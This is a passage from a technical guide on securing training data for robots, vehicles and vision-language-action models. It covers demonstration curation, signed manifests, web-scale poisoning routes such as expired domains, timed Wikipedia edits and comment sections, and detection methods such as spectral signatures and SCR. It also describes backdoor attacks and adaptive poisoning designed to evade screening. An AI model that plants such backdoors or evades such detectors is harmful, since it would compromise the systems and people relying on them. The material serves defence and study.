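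Whether a score helps can also depend on the policy. Filtering by jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes, made no clear difference to a simple imitation policy. For a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, it raised the success rate to 21.2%, compared with 11.6% under random selection. These training results come from one simulated task. Bassi also rebuilt the failed score from its published description, so the original code might behave differently.

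A score that is good at finding bad demonstrations can still lead to a bad policy. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, mixed 16 good demonstrations with 64 in which the robot dropped a bowl too early. Curating with the score that best separated the two groups produced a policy that succeeded 13.3% of the time. Curating with a score that separated them less well, based on how closely the arm's path matched known good runs, produced one that succeeded 90% of the time.

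Bedi's experiment made it unnecessarily hard for the scores to do well, though. Every filter kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, so even a perfect score would have left at least 44 bad ones in the training set. Some results also varied widely across three training runs. Bedi's earlier *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) adds that scores based only on the robot's actions missed structural errors. Both papers recommend judging a filter by the policy trained on the demonstrations it keeps. A random filter that keeps the same number of demonstrations is a good comparison.

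### Trace successes and failures back to demonstrations

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, dispense with signs of quality and estimate how much each demonstration helps the policy succeed. Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. The steps are:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
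2. Run it m times and score each run R = +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For every action in those runs, estimate how strongly each recorded step pushed the policy towards it.
4. Add up these effects for each demonstration, counting a push towards a failed run as harm.
5. Drop the demonstrations with the lowest totals, or add the highest-scoring ones from a new batch, and retrain.

Step 3 compares an action a′ that the policy took on seeing o′ with a recorded pair (o, a):

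I = −∇log π(a′ | o′)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ(o, a)

The term −C⁻¹∇ℓ(o, a) is the direction in which the policy's parameters would move if the recorded pair counted more. C is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The term ∇log π(a′ | o′) is the direction that makes the action more likely. I is positive when the two directions broadly agree. Step 4 then gives demonstration d its total:

S(d) = (1/m) Σᵣ (Rᵣ / T) Σ I

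The inner sum runs over every action in run r and every recorded step in d, and T is the number of steps in a run. If S(d) is positive, giving d more weight should raise the expected return, which here is the average of R. With n demonstrations in training, removing d should change that return by about −S(d)/n. C is far too large to compute exactly for a modern network, so Agia and colleagues approximate it and compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers.

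The researchers tested CUPID on three real tasks with a Franka arm, using 25 scoring runs for each. In the first, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and 40 showed it being picked up and placed. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the original policy failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. In the second task, pulling a book from a shelf, success rose from 44% to 84%. In the third, tying a rope around a cleat, it improved by 38% on average.

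Removing data didn't always help. The team also ran tests on three simulated tasks from RoboMimic, a public benchmark, with 300 demonstrations for each task. For lifting a cube, about 15% of the data was enough. For fitting a square nut on a peg, dropping almost any demonstration made the policy worse. The largest gains came in a two-armed transport task, where a version of CUPID that also scored quality beat the published diffusion policy with less than a third of the data.

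CUPID can find only the weaknesses that the conditions in its scoring runs expose. It found the weakness in sliding because the researchers had shifted the weight for those runs. It is also not a poison detector, because a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the scoring runs causes no failures to trace.

### What the other methods measure

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each group of training examples changes the policy's error on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task, without scoring runs of the policy. Low error doesn't guarantee success, but on one simulated task, selecting data this way worked nearly as well as selecting by actual success. Training on the chosen tenth of the data gave seven times the success rate of training on all of it.

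Re-Mix assigns weights to whole datasets. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, compare the policy's loss Lᵢ on each dataset i with that of a reference policy trained beforehand:

min over θ, max over α: Σᵢ αᵢ [ Lᵢ(π) − Lᵢ(π_ref) ]

The weights α, which add up to 1, shift towards datasets that the policy π still fits less well than the reference policy does. A dataset that neither policy can fit gets little weight. However, the actions need to be scaled carefully. In a test of the basic optimisation with one set of real recordings and another with random actions, the random set received 94% of the weight under one scaling method and 16% under a better one.

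Policies trained with Re-Mix's weights did 38% better than with uniform weights and 32% better than with weights chosen by experts. *ProMix* (2026) reimplemented Re-Mix for comparison and found a smaller advantage, with 74.8% success against 68.4% for uniform weights. ProMix's own method scored 76.2%, which the paper treats as a tie with Re-Mix, but its search for weights used about a tenth as much compute.

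Two other methods work without robot runs or a target task. DemInf estimates the mutual information between observations O and actions A:

I(O; A) = H(A) − H(A | O)

H measures unpredictability, so the score is high when actions vary across the dataset but are predictable from what the robot sees. SCIZOR trains a network to estimate progress towards the goal, then removes near-duplicates and stretches with little progress.

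| Method | What it measures | What it selects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | Effect on success in test runs | Demonstrations | 25–100 robot runs, plus about as much computing as training |
| DataMIL | Effect on error in held-out demonstrations | Groups of examples | Extra computation through a full training run, or many training runs |
| Re-Mix | Room for improvement on each dataset | Dataset weights | Two extra training runs |
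| DemInf | Varied but predictable actions | Demonstrations | Training an estimator |
| SCIZOR | Progress and duplication | Short stretches | Training a progress predictor |

### When diversity beats quality

CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so ten near-copies of a useful one can all rank highly. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TUCO*, add a bonus for demonstrations that influence the test runs in ways the chosen set doesn't yet cover. They trained a real robot on ten real demonstrations per task plus 600 chosen from 1,200 simulated ones, and ran 40 trials of each task:

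| How the 600 were chosen | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| For diversity alone (FAKTUAL) | 10% | 75% | 100% | 61.7% |
| DataMIL | 22.5% | 65% | 100% | 62.5% |
| CUPID | 75% | 65% | 80% | 73.3% |
| TUCO | 82.5% | 75% | 100% | 85.8% |
| No selection, all 1,200 used | 17.5% | 40% | 20% | 25.8% |

Selecting demonstrations for diversity alone matched the best result on two tasks and nearly failed on the third. Simulated demonstrations can differ in ways that don't matter to a real robot, and a pure diversity score rewards those differences too. Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison to test their own method, and they had only successful runs for scoring, so CUPID had no failed runs to use.

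Their simulated tests suggest that the amount of data kept also matters. When they kept 5% or 10% of the pool, a version that selected mainly for coverage beat ranking by usefulness in five of six comparisons. At 25% and above, it won only one of nine. This is weak evidence, because most of the gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs. A plausible explanation is that duplicates waste a larger share of a small selection.

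The balance between quality and diversity also depends on the task. Quality matters more when the robot must be precise, as with the rope, or when many demonstrations fail outright, while diversity matters more when the task tolerates sloppy motion or conditions may change after training. In the bin task, DemInf treated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as poor quality, and the resulting policy kept sliding.

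Recordings also need to cover the right combinations of conditions. The book task had two backgrounds and two arrangements, with 60 demonstrations of a lone book against white, 20 of a stack against white, 40 of a stack against dark and none of a lone book against dark. The policy learned to associate a white background with the pull that suits a lone book, and knocked stacked books off the shelf. CUPID needed 25 robot runs to trace the problem, but a two-by-two table of background and arrangement would have shown the missing combination before training began.

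## Protect the data between sensor and training run

Careful selection achieves little if someone can swap the files afterwards. A driving clip passes through a vehicle, a network, a storage system, a labelling firm and several scripts before a model trains on it, and someone could alter it at any of these points. Standard cryptography can expose nearly all such changes, but not a clip that was already misleading when the camera recorded it.

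Suppose the delivery van from the coverage table records a thirteenth cyclist on a rainy night. Months later, the developer wants to confirm that the training job is reading that same clip.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, and changing one pixel in a frame changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer who kept a frame's hash can recompute it later to see whether the frame has changed.

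This fails if the attacker can also edit the stored hash, which is why developers add a digital signature. The signer has a private key and gives everyone else the matching public key. To sign a document M, the signer computes

s = Sign(private key, H(M))

where H is the hash function. Anyone can check s against M with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid s.

Developers can sign a manifest, a list of all the files with their hashes, instead of signing every frame. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has a manifest format for trained models, and NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, proposed extending the format to datasets.

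The manifest for a very short clip might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters. An attacker has changed one frame.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash recomputed today |
|---|---|---|
| frame_001 | 7c1e04ab | 7c1e04ab |
| frame_002 | 93d5f210 | e08b6c47 |
| frame_003 | 1fa8820d | 1fa8820d |
| steering_log | b46709ce | b46709ce |

PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* gives the order of checks in one public tool: the tool verifies the signature first and then recomputes the file hashes. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows, the user also states whose signature to expect. Which check fails depends on how far the attacker went:

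| What the attacker did | Manifest signature | Signer's identity | File hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed frame 2 | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Also put the new hash in the manifest | **Fail** | Not reached | Not reached |
| Also signed the new manifest with another key | Pass | **Fail** | Not reached |
| Signed it with the van's stolen key | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Put a sticker on a stop sign before the van drove past | Pass | Pass | Pass |

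The last two rows show the limits of the method. A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key supplied the data and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the holder is honest or that the scene was genuine. The person who recorded the three poisoned episodes in the smolVLA experiment could have signed all three, and every check would have passed.

### One clip from van to training job

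Signing should start in the vehicle. The van's recorder collects the camera frames, laser points and steering log, builds a manifest of them, and signs it with a key stored in a tamper-resistant chip. Without this step, a technician at the depot could replace files on the van's disk before the upload and leave no trace. Each manifest also needs a running number, so that a missing or repeated clip is easy to spot. But an attacker who has taken over the recorder's software, or who feeds false images into the camera cable, will still get a valid signature on false data.

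During the upload, an impostor could pose as a van and send fake clips. The server should therefore accept connections only from vehicles whose certificates it recognises, and verify the manifest before storing anything. The van should check the server's certificate too, or it may send its recordings to the wrong server.

The clip then goes into write-once storage, which prevents anyone, even an administrator, from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. This protects the archive from a stolen password or a disgruntled engineer. Corrections go in as new files. For example, when software blurs the cyclist's face for privacy, the frames no longer match the van's signature, so the blurring service has to sign the new version and record the hash of the original. The developer then relies on the blurring service as well as the van.

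A labelling firm needs to see each clip but not change it, so the developer can send a copy and accept back only a label file that identifies the clip by its hash. A second person, who has no permission to edit labels, then approves them. A dishonest labeller would need an accomplice or a careless approver, and an approver with thousands of labels to check may well be careless. The approver may also miss clean-label poisoning, because the labels look correct.

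Before training, the developer freezes the dataset by signing a manifest that covers the clips, labels, conversion code and sampling weights. The weights are easy to forget, but anyone who can set them as high as in the sofa example can amplify one poisoned clip 500-fold without altering a recording.

Large archives need layered manifests, because the SHA-256 hashes of a billion frames take up 32 GB. Each clip can have its own manifest, and a top manifest can list the hashes of the clip manifests. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the media provenance standards body C2PA, describes a similar arrangement for training data in many files, with one top-level record that includes each file.

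When the training job starts, it checks the top manifest's signature and then the clips. If a processor core can hash 1 GB per second, a petabyte would take more than eleven days on one core but less than three hours on 100 cores, provided the disks can read the data that fast. The job can also check each clip when loading it, which catches files changed after the job starts.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises developers to check the database's certificate before a training run, and to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. Someone who can edit the training code could delete this check, so the system that launches the job should also verify a signature on the code.

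### The joint guidance of May 2025

The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers AI in general and gives ten practices. How well each one suits vehicles and robots is a matter of judgement:

| Practice | Fit with fleet and robot data |
|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Good: machines can log the origin of each clip automatically |
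| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transport | Good, and cheap |
| 3. Sign the original data and each revision | Good for new vehicles, hard for older ones with no secure place for a key |
| 4. Use trusted infrastructure, including secure enclaves | Practical for handling keys, expensive for processing petabytes of video |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Good: this is how developers separate labelling from approval |
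| 6. Encrypt data | Good for privacy, but does little against insiders who have access |
| 7. Use certified storage devices | Feasible in a data centre, hard on a cheap robot arm |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Mixed: blurring faces works, but training on data that stays in each vehicle makes the data harder to inspect |
| 9. Delete data securely | Hard to combine with write-once storage |
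| 10. Repeat risk assessments | Good, especially when a new supplier joins |

Practice 9 conflicts with practice 1, which calls for an append-only record of changes. The guidance allows for cases where developers need to delete old material, and privacy law may require them to. Developers can encrypt each clip with its own key and destroy the key when the clip must be deleted. The clip's hash stays in the record, but nobody can view the clip.

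The guidance also calls for a new database entry, with the changes documented, whenever someone permanently resizes, crops or flips a piece of data. This could require a lot of storage. A team that stores five variants of each of a million clips would have six million entries. The rule doesn't apply to temporary changes, so the team can instead generate the variants during training and keep the code version and random seed needed to recreate them.

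The guidance groups the risks into three areas. For the data supply chain, it recommends checking and signing datasets on arrival and asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier can truthfully sign such a certificate without ever having checked for poisoning. For maliciously modified data, the guidance recommends removing anomalies before every training run, and also covers accidental faults such as missing metadata and duplicates. The third area is data drift, in which the inputs to a working system gradually move away from its training data. Developers should watch for this and retrain.

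Some of this advice is doubtful for autonomous systems. The guidance suggests countering poison by adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This will do little if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of how much clean data there is, as the language-model experiments suggest.

The guidance also treats slow changes in accuracy as a sign of drift and abrupt ones as a sign of attack. But the first snow of winter can lower a car's accuracy overnight, while a backdoor may barely affect accuracy, as in the *BadNets* experiment.

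### Expired domains and timed edits

The supply-chain advice draws on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which demonstrated how an outsider could get poisoned data into a dataset. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was compiled. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address.

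The researchers examined ten such datasets. At 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. They bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests, and found more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. (Their server returned only an error message.)

They then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none.

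Their other attack relies on timed edits to Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and the snapshot software goes through the articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before the software reaches a page stays in the snapshot, even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though their estimate didn't account for limits on editing or bans on suspicious addresses.

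Checking downloaded images against published hashes stops the expired-domain attack. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets published SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. However, the check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images, many presumably just resized or re-encoded. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches one.

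For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed snapshotting articles in random order over 24 hours. They estimated that this would protect 89.5% of articles from an edit timed at random. They also proposed holding back each snapshot so that trusted editors could correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted edits from 50% to 90%.

Since then, researchers have found a route that needs neither an expired domain nor good timing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled web pages. When they replaced comments with poisoned text in saved copies, 71.9% of the replacements survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to clean web text:

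0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 times. Moderators and spam filters would raise that number, since the estimate doesn't allow for deleted comments.

Hashes don't help here, because the poison is already on the page when the curator first saves it. The effect on models was also limited. Graf and colleagues trained small language models on text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models learned the preference. After further training on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

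A robotics company that never downloads web text or images may still build its VLA on a model that someone else trained on them. Even if the company signs every clip from its own machines, its VLA could inherit poison from that model. Neither study tested whether web poison would survive training on robot data and change a robot's actions.

### Records that follow each policy version

Robotics teams retrain often, and after several rounds they can struggle to work out which recordings went into which policy. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that tracks this. After each recorded run, an AI model reviews the camera images and other evidence and records whether the task succeeded and where it went wrong. The system then applies rules to decide whether the run may be used for training. If a person overrules the decision, the system records who did so, what they changed and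 what evidence they cited.

Before training starts, the system writes a "dataset lock", a fixed list of the chosen runs with their hashes. It then links the trained policy to that lock, the policy it came from and the version of the training code. Runs that fail review stay out of the main training set but remain on record. The developer can trace any policy back to its recordings, or find every policy that used a suspect recording.

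The researchers first tested the review step on 500 runs from 25 tasks. It matched the experts' decision on what to do for 96.4% of them. Of the 194 runs the experts had rejected, it let 2.1% into the training set, compared with 16% when the AI model only watched the video and gave a verdict.

They then compared RoboLineage with an expert's usual workflow on eight other tasks. Each workflow was used to choose 60 demonstrations from the same 100. The resulting policies succeeded in 92.7% of trials with RoboLineage and 93.1% with the expert's workflow. In a separate timing test, operators needed 54 minutes to collect and prepare 30 runs, down from 130 minutes. The written records increased storage by less than 0.1%, and optional saved images added another 22.5%.

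These results show that good records needn't slow a small laboratory down. They are weak evidence about security, because the rejected runs were poor recordings rather than deliberate poison, and a poisoned run can look like a success. *RoboLineage* also didn't test large fleets or measure the effect of the locks and provenance records separately. A developer worried about insiders would still need to sign each lock or put it in write-once storage, because someone who can rewrite both the files and the records can make the hashes match.

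### Recordings from outside contributors

Community datasets are harder to protect because anyone may contribute. As Bühler and Schutera noted, a poisoner can reuse existing recordings, and the developer can easily check for this. If a new upload contains video with the same hash as an older episode but a different instruction or actions, someone should look at it. Re-encoding the video changes its hash, so this check catches only attackers who reuse the file unchanged.

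A limit on contributions slows poisoning only if each contributor is a separate person. An attacker who needs k poisoned episodes under a limit of c per account needs k/c accounts, rounded up. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need 23 accounts to contribute the 230 episodes that Bühler and Schutera estimate for the LeRobot collection. If three episodes are enough, the attacker needs only one account. Limits therefore work better when the success of poisoning depends on the share of bad data than when it depends on the number of bad episodes.

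Identity checks determine how hard it is for an attacker to get those 23 accounts. Anyone can create 23 email addresses in an afternoon, but faking 23 verified laboratories is much harder. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that an attacker with many fake Wikipedia accounts could keep restoring a bad edit. Strict checks will also turn away hobbyists, who may have the unusual homes and objects that a dataset lacks. One compromise is to let anyone upload but give unverified contributors a much lower limit. It makes sense to apply limits to each cell of the coverage table as well as to the whole dataset, so that no single unverified contributor supplies most of the data for a condition such as rainy nights.

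New uploads should wait in quarantine, in storage that training jobs can't read, until someone reviews the episodes and approves their release. Waiting achieves little without that review. Wikipedia benefits from a delay because thousands of editors are looking for vandalism, but a new robot dataset may have no viewers at all.

Spot checks like those in the earlier threat-model entry can easily miss poison. If three episodes in a batch of fifty are poisoned, watching three at random gives only a 17% chance of seeing any of them. A 95% chance would require watching 31. Watching all fifty takes twelve and a half minutes at 15 seconds each, so for a small dataset it's easier to do that. A reviewer would probably notice an arm that ignores the brick and moves to a fixed position, but could easily miss a slight change in grip.

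Approval should apply to one exact version of the data. If the training script downloads the dataset again from the contributor's page, the contributor can change it after the review. The same weakness made expired domains useful to attackers. The developer should keep a copy of the approved files and add their hashes to the signed manifest.

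## Screen the data for poisoned examples

A recording can have a valid signature and a reviewer's approval and still be poisoned, so developers also search the contents of the data. They usually start with checks that need almost no computation per clip and finish with those that require training a model. Researchers have tested the methods that require training mostly on small labelled photographs, and several of these methods fail when the label is a steering angle or a joint movement.

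### Format, physics and agreement between sensors

Format checks confirm that timestamps run forwards, that no frames are missing and that the arm can reach every recorded joint angle. For a VLA, it also helps to list every word in the instructions with the number of contributors who used it. The trigger in the smolVLA experiment, "!Imperio", would stand out in such a list, but an ordinary word used as a trigger would not.

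A physics check compares the recorded actions with the motion that followed. A car with speed v, wheelbase L and front-wheel angle δ turns at roughly

ω = v tan δ / L

radians per second. Suppose a dishonest labeller changes one steering entry to 10° left while the delivery van, with a 3-metre wheelbase, is doing 15 metres per second. The formula gives 0.88 radians, or about 50°, per second. The sideways acceleration, vω, would be 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. The van's gyroscope, meanwhile, recorded it going straight. Either contradiction is enough to reject the clip.

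A similar check would have caught the smolVLA poison. Each poisoned episode repeated a single observation for its full length while the recorded commands directed the arm to a fixed position, so the recording shows the arm staying still through 15 seconds of commands to move.

Physics checks miss poisoned examples when the harmful motion is physically possible. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes poisoned demonstrations that change only one segment of a task and use only motions the arm can perform. An attacker with a robot or a car can also perform the bad action and record it.

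Developers can also compare data from different sensors. If someone pastes a traffic cone into a camera image, the lidar data recorded at the same moment won't show it. With a lidar that sends a beam every 0.2° horizontally and vertically, a real cone 70 cm tall and 30 cm wide should return about 40 laser points at 20 metres. If the lidar shows only flat road there, the image is suspect. At 100 metres the same cone would return only about two points, so their absence would be weak evidence of tampering. The check also misses a real cone that an attacker put on the road, and it is weak against mud, which is nearly flat.

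### Duplicates, labels and neighbours

A hash check misses near-copies, so the developer compares embeddings and looks for pairs with almost the same observation but very different labels or actions. Some of these pairs will be legitimate, since two good drivers may pass the same parked lorry at different distances.

Label-consistency checks work without such pairs. The developer splits the data into five parts, trains a classifier on four of them, and compares its predictions with the labels in the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been checked. If a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", the prediction and the label should differ. It's important to keep all of one contributor's pictures in the same part, because otherwise the classifier may learn the wrong label from some of an attacker's pictures and confirm it in the others. Clean-label poisoning passes this check because its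 labels are correct.

A nearest-neighbour check can find some clean-label poison. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, describe one such method, Deep k-NN, which uses the features of a lightly fine-tuned model. Features are the numbers that a network computes in one of its inner layers. The method scores each example by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

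d(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖φ(x) − φ(xⱼ)‖

Here φ(x) is the list of features for example x, and the sum runs over its neighbours xⱼ. Poisoned examples tend to lie further from their neighbours than clean ones in the same class. But if an attacker plants 20 similar pictures and k is 5, the poisoned pictures will be each other's neighbours and their scores will be low. A larger k avoids this, but it also gives high scores to rare, genuine scenes.

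Training loss can also help identify poisoned examples. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes methods that treat examples with unusually low loss early in training as likely poison. A trigger that always appears with the same label is an easy rule to learn, so the network fits those examples before ordinary ones. Examples with randomly wrong labels keep a high loss for a long time because no simple rule explains them. Low loss is a poor clue in driving data, where thousands of frames of empty motorway are just as easy to fit as poisoned examples.

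### Spectral signatures

The best-known way to inspect learned features dates from 2018. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, noticed that a network trained on poisoned images exaggerates the trigger internally, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. That makes poisoned images stand out in the features even when they don't in the pixels. The method has six steps:

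1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take the features R(xᵢ) of every example with one label, usually from a late layer.
3. Subtract their mean, R̄.
4. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which the centred features vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other labels, and retrain from scratch.

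The score in step 5 is

τᵢ = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v )²

This made-up case has two features instead of hundreds. Five pictures are labeled "speed limit", but one of them is really a stop sign with a yellow square. The mean of the five feature vectors is (3, 4).

| Picture | Features | Minus the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, A | (2, 1) | (−1, −3) | 9 |
| Speed limit, B | (4, 1) | (1, −3) | 9 |
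| Speed limit, C | (2, 3) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Speed limit, D | (4, 3) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Stop sign with yellow square | (3, 12) | (0, 8) | 64 |

The second feature varies far more than the first, so v is (0, 1) and the score is the square of the second centred number. The stop sign scores 64, seven times as much as any genuine picture.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the two groups must separate. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, below one half, and let σ² be an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The condition is

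‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the two μ are the groups' average features. If it holds, there is a cut-off on the size of the projection that leaves less than a share ε of the clean examples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones below.

The guarantee's condition gets harder to meet as poisoned examples get rarer. The averages must be about 11σ apart at ε = 5% and about 77σ apart at ε = 0.1%. The method can work with smaller gaps, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A developer can't check the condition in advance, because that would require knowing which examples are poisoned.

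The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 500 poisoned images to one class, and in their eight main tests at most seven were left after one round of removal. When they added 250 instead, 57 were left in the worst case. The retrained model in that case misread 2% of triggered images, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images.

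Tran and colleagues gave the spectral signatures method an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removed 1.5 times that many. A developer who doesn't know which class is poisoned has to remove that many images from every class. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) reported in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that, in a later test on entirely clean data, the method removed 15% of the images.

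Activation clustering, also from 2018, uses the same features. It splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poison if the two are clearly distinct. It assumes that poisoned examples form a separate cluster, so it could mistake a small cluster of genuine stop signs photographed at night for poison.

### Attacks that blend in

Attackers soon found ways to remove the gap that both methods rely on. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures with the poisoned class already identified and let the method flag 135 of the 800 images, although only 100 were poisoned. The method still found none of the poisoned images in most tests and about half of them in one.

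Qi and colleagues designed attacks to defeat this kind of screening. Besides the usual mislabelled images, their attacker adds some that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Because the trigger no longer always goes with the attacker's label, the network's prediction has to depend on the rest of the image too, and its features for poisoned and clean images overlap. The poisoned images also carry weaker, more varied versions of the trigger than the attacker uses later.

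They tested two versions on CIFAR-10. Adaptive-Blend spreads a faint pattern over the image, and Adaptive-Patch adds small patches. Each used 150 mislabelled images, about 0.3% of the data. This table gives the share of those images that four methods removed, with the ordinary sticker attack from *BadNets* for comparison:

| Screening method | *BadNets* attack | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
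| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by estimating the normal variation more carefully. SCAn separates what identifies a class from the variation within it. The Adaptive-Patch trigger still worked on 94.8% of images after screening with SPECTRE and retraining.

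Adaptive-Blend's poisoned examples were harder to detect, but its trigger worked less often, at 76.5% of the time compared with 89.0% for the ordinary blended attack. Qi and colleagues also found that their attacks became much easier to detect when they used around 1,000 mislabelled images.

### The best current results on photographs

The strongest recent figures come from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*. Their method starts with a small set of pictures that the developer trusts, 30 per class by default. For each suspect picture with features h, it finds the mixture of trusted pictures from the same class that comes closest, then keeps what the mixture can't explain:

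r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

The weights αⱼ are zero or more and add up to 1. The method can match a dark picture of a stop sign mainly to dark trusted pictures, so being dark doesn't make it suspicious. It then looks for a direction that many of the leftovers r in a class share. If one class has a much stronger shared direction than the others, SCR flags the pictures in that class that lie furthest along it, using a cut-off based on the trusted pictures.

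Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors on three sets of photographs, using up to twelve attacks on each set. The table shows SCR and the three other detectors with the best averages. The first figure in each pair is the average share of poisoned images that the detector caught, and the second is the share of clean images it flagged by mistake.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Lowest catch rate in any test |
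|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 98.2% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 17.2% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 0% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 17.6% |

The last column is the most useful to a defender, who can't choose the attack. Confusion Training adds clean images with wrong labels so that the network has trouble fitting anything but the poison. It caught every poisoned image in some tests and none in others. SPECTRE did badly on several attacks even though the researchers gave it the poisoned class and the number of poisoned images.

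SCR caught 98.6% of Adaptive-Blend images on CIFAR-10, but that test used 1% poison, more than three times as much as Qi and colleagues had used, and more poison makes the attack easier to spot. The Tiny ImageNet result is better evidence because SCR caught 98.7% with 0.3% poison.

False alarms can also be concentrated in one class, even when the average rate is low. In one clean-label test on CIFAR-10, SCR caught all 500 poisoned images and flagged 2.44% of the clean ones, or about 1,200. All of these false alarms were in the attacked class, which lost more than a quarter of its 4,500 clean images. The retrained models' overall accuracy still stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of models trained on the original clean data, and the trigger worked less than 1% of the time on average.

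These results come from Yang and colleagues' tests of their own method, on small photographs with one target class per attack. *RPP* (2026) instead aims for a mathematical guarantee, and claims to be the first certified detector of poisoned training samples. It is designed to keep working when some classes are much larger than others, as they are in driving data.

Gupta and Passerone built a detector for image collections that software gathers from the web. It needs no class labels. They ran 500 normal and 500 altered pictures through ImageBind, a large pretrained model, and trained four types of simple classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. After training on 100 pictures, the best type, a support vector machine, classified all the rest correctly. It also did best on larger tests, two of which used photographs of faces instead of the everyday objects it had trained on. The full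 evaluation covered 176,200 images.

Gupta and Passerone, though, made the altered pictures by adding noise calculated to fool a finished classifier, as in an evasion attack, not to plant a backdoor during training. They let each pixel value change by up to 0.1, which is about 25 of 256 brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Their experiments measure whether the detector recognises this noise, not whether training on the pictures would harm a model. The detector was less successful against the Carlini and Wagner attack, a subtler kind of noise that it hadn't trained on. The *BadNets* pictures contain a yellow sticky note rather than such noise, so there is little reason to expect this detector to find them.

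### Why robot and driving data are harder to screen

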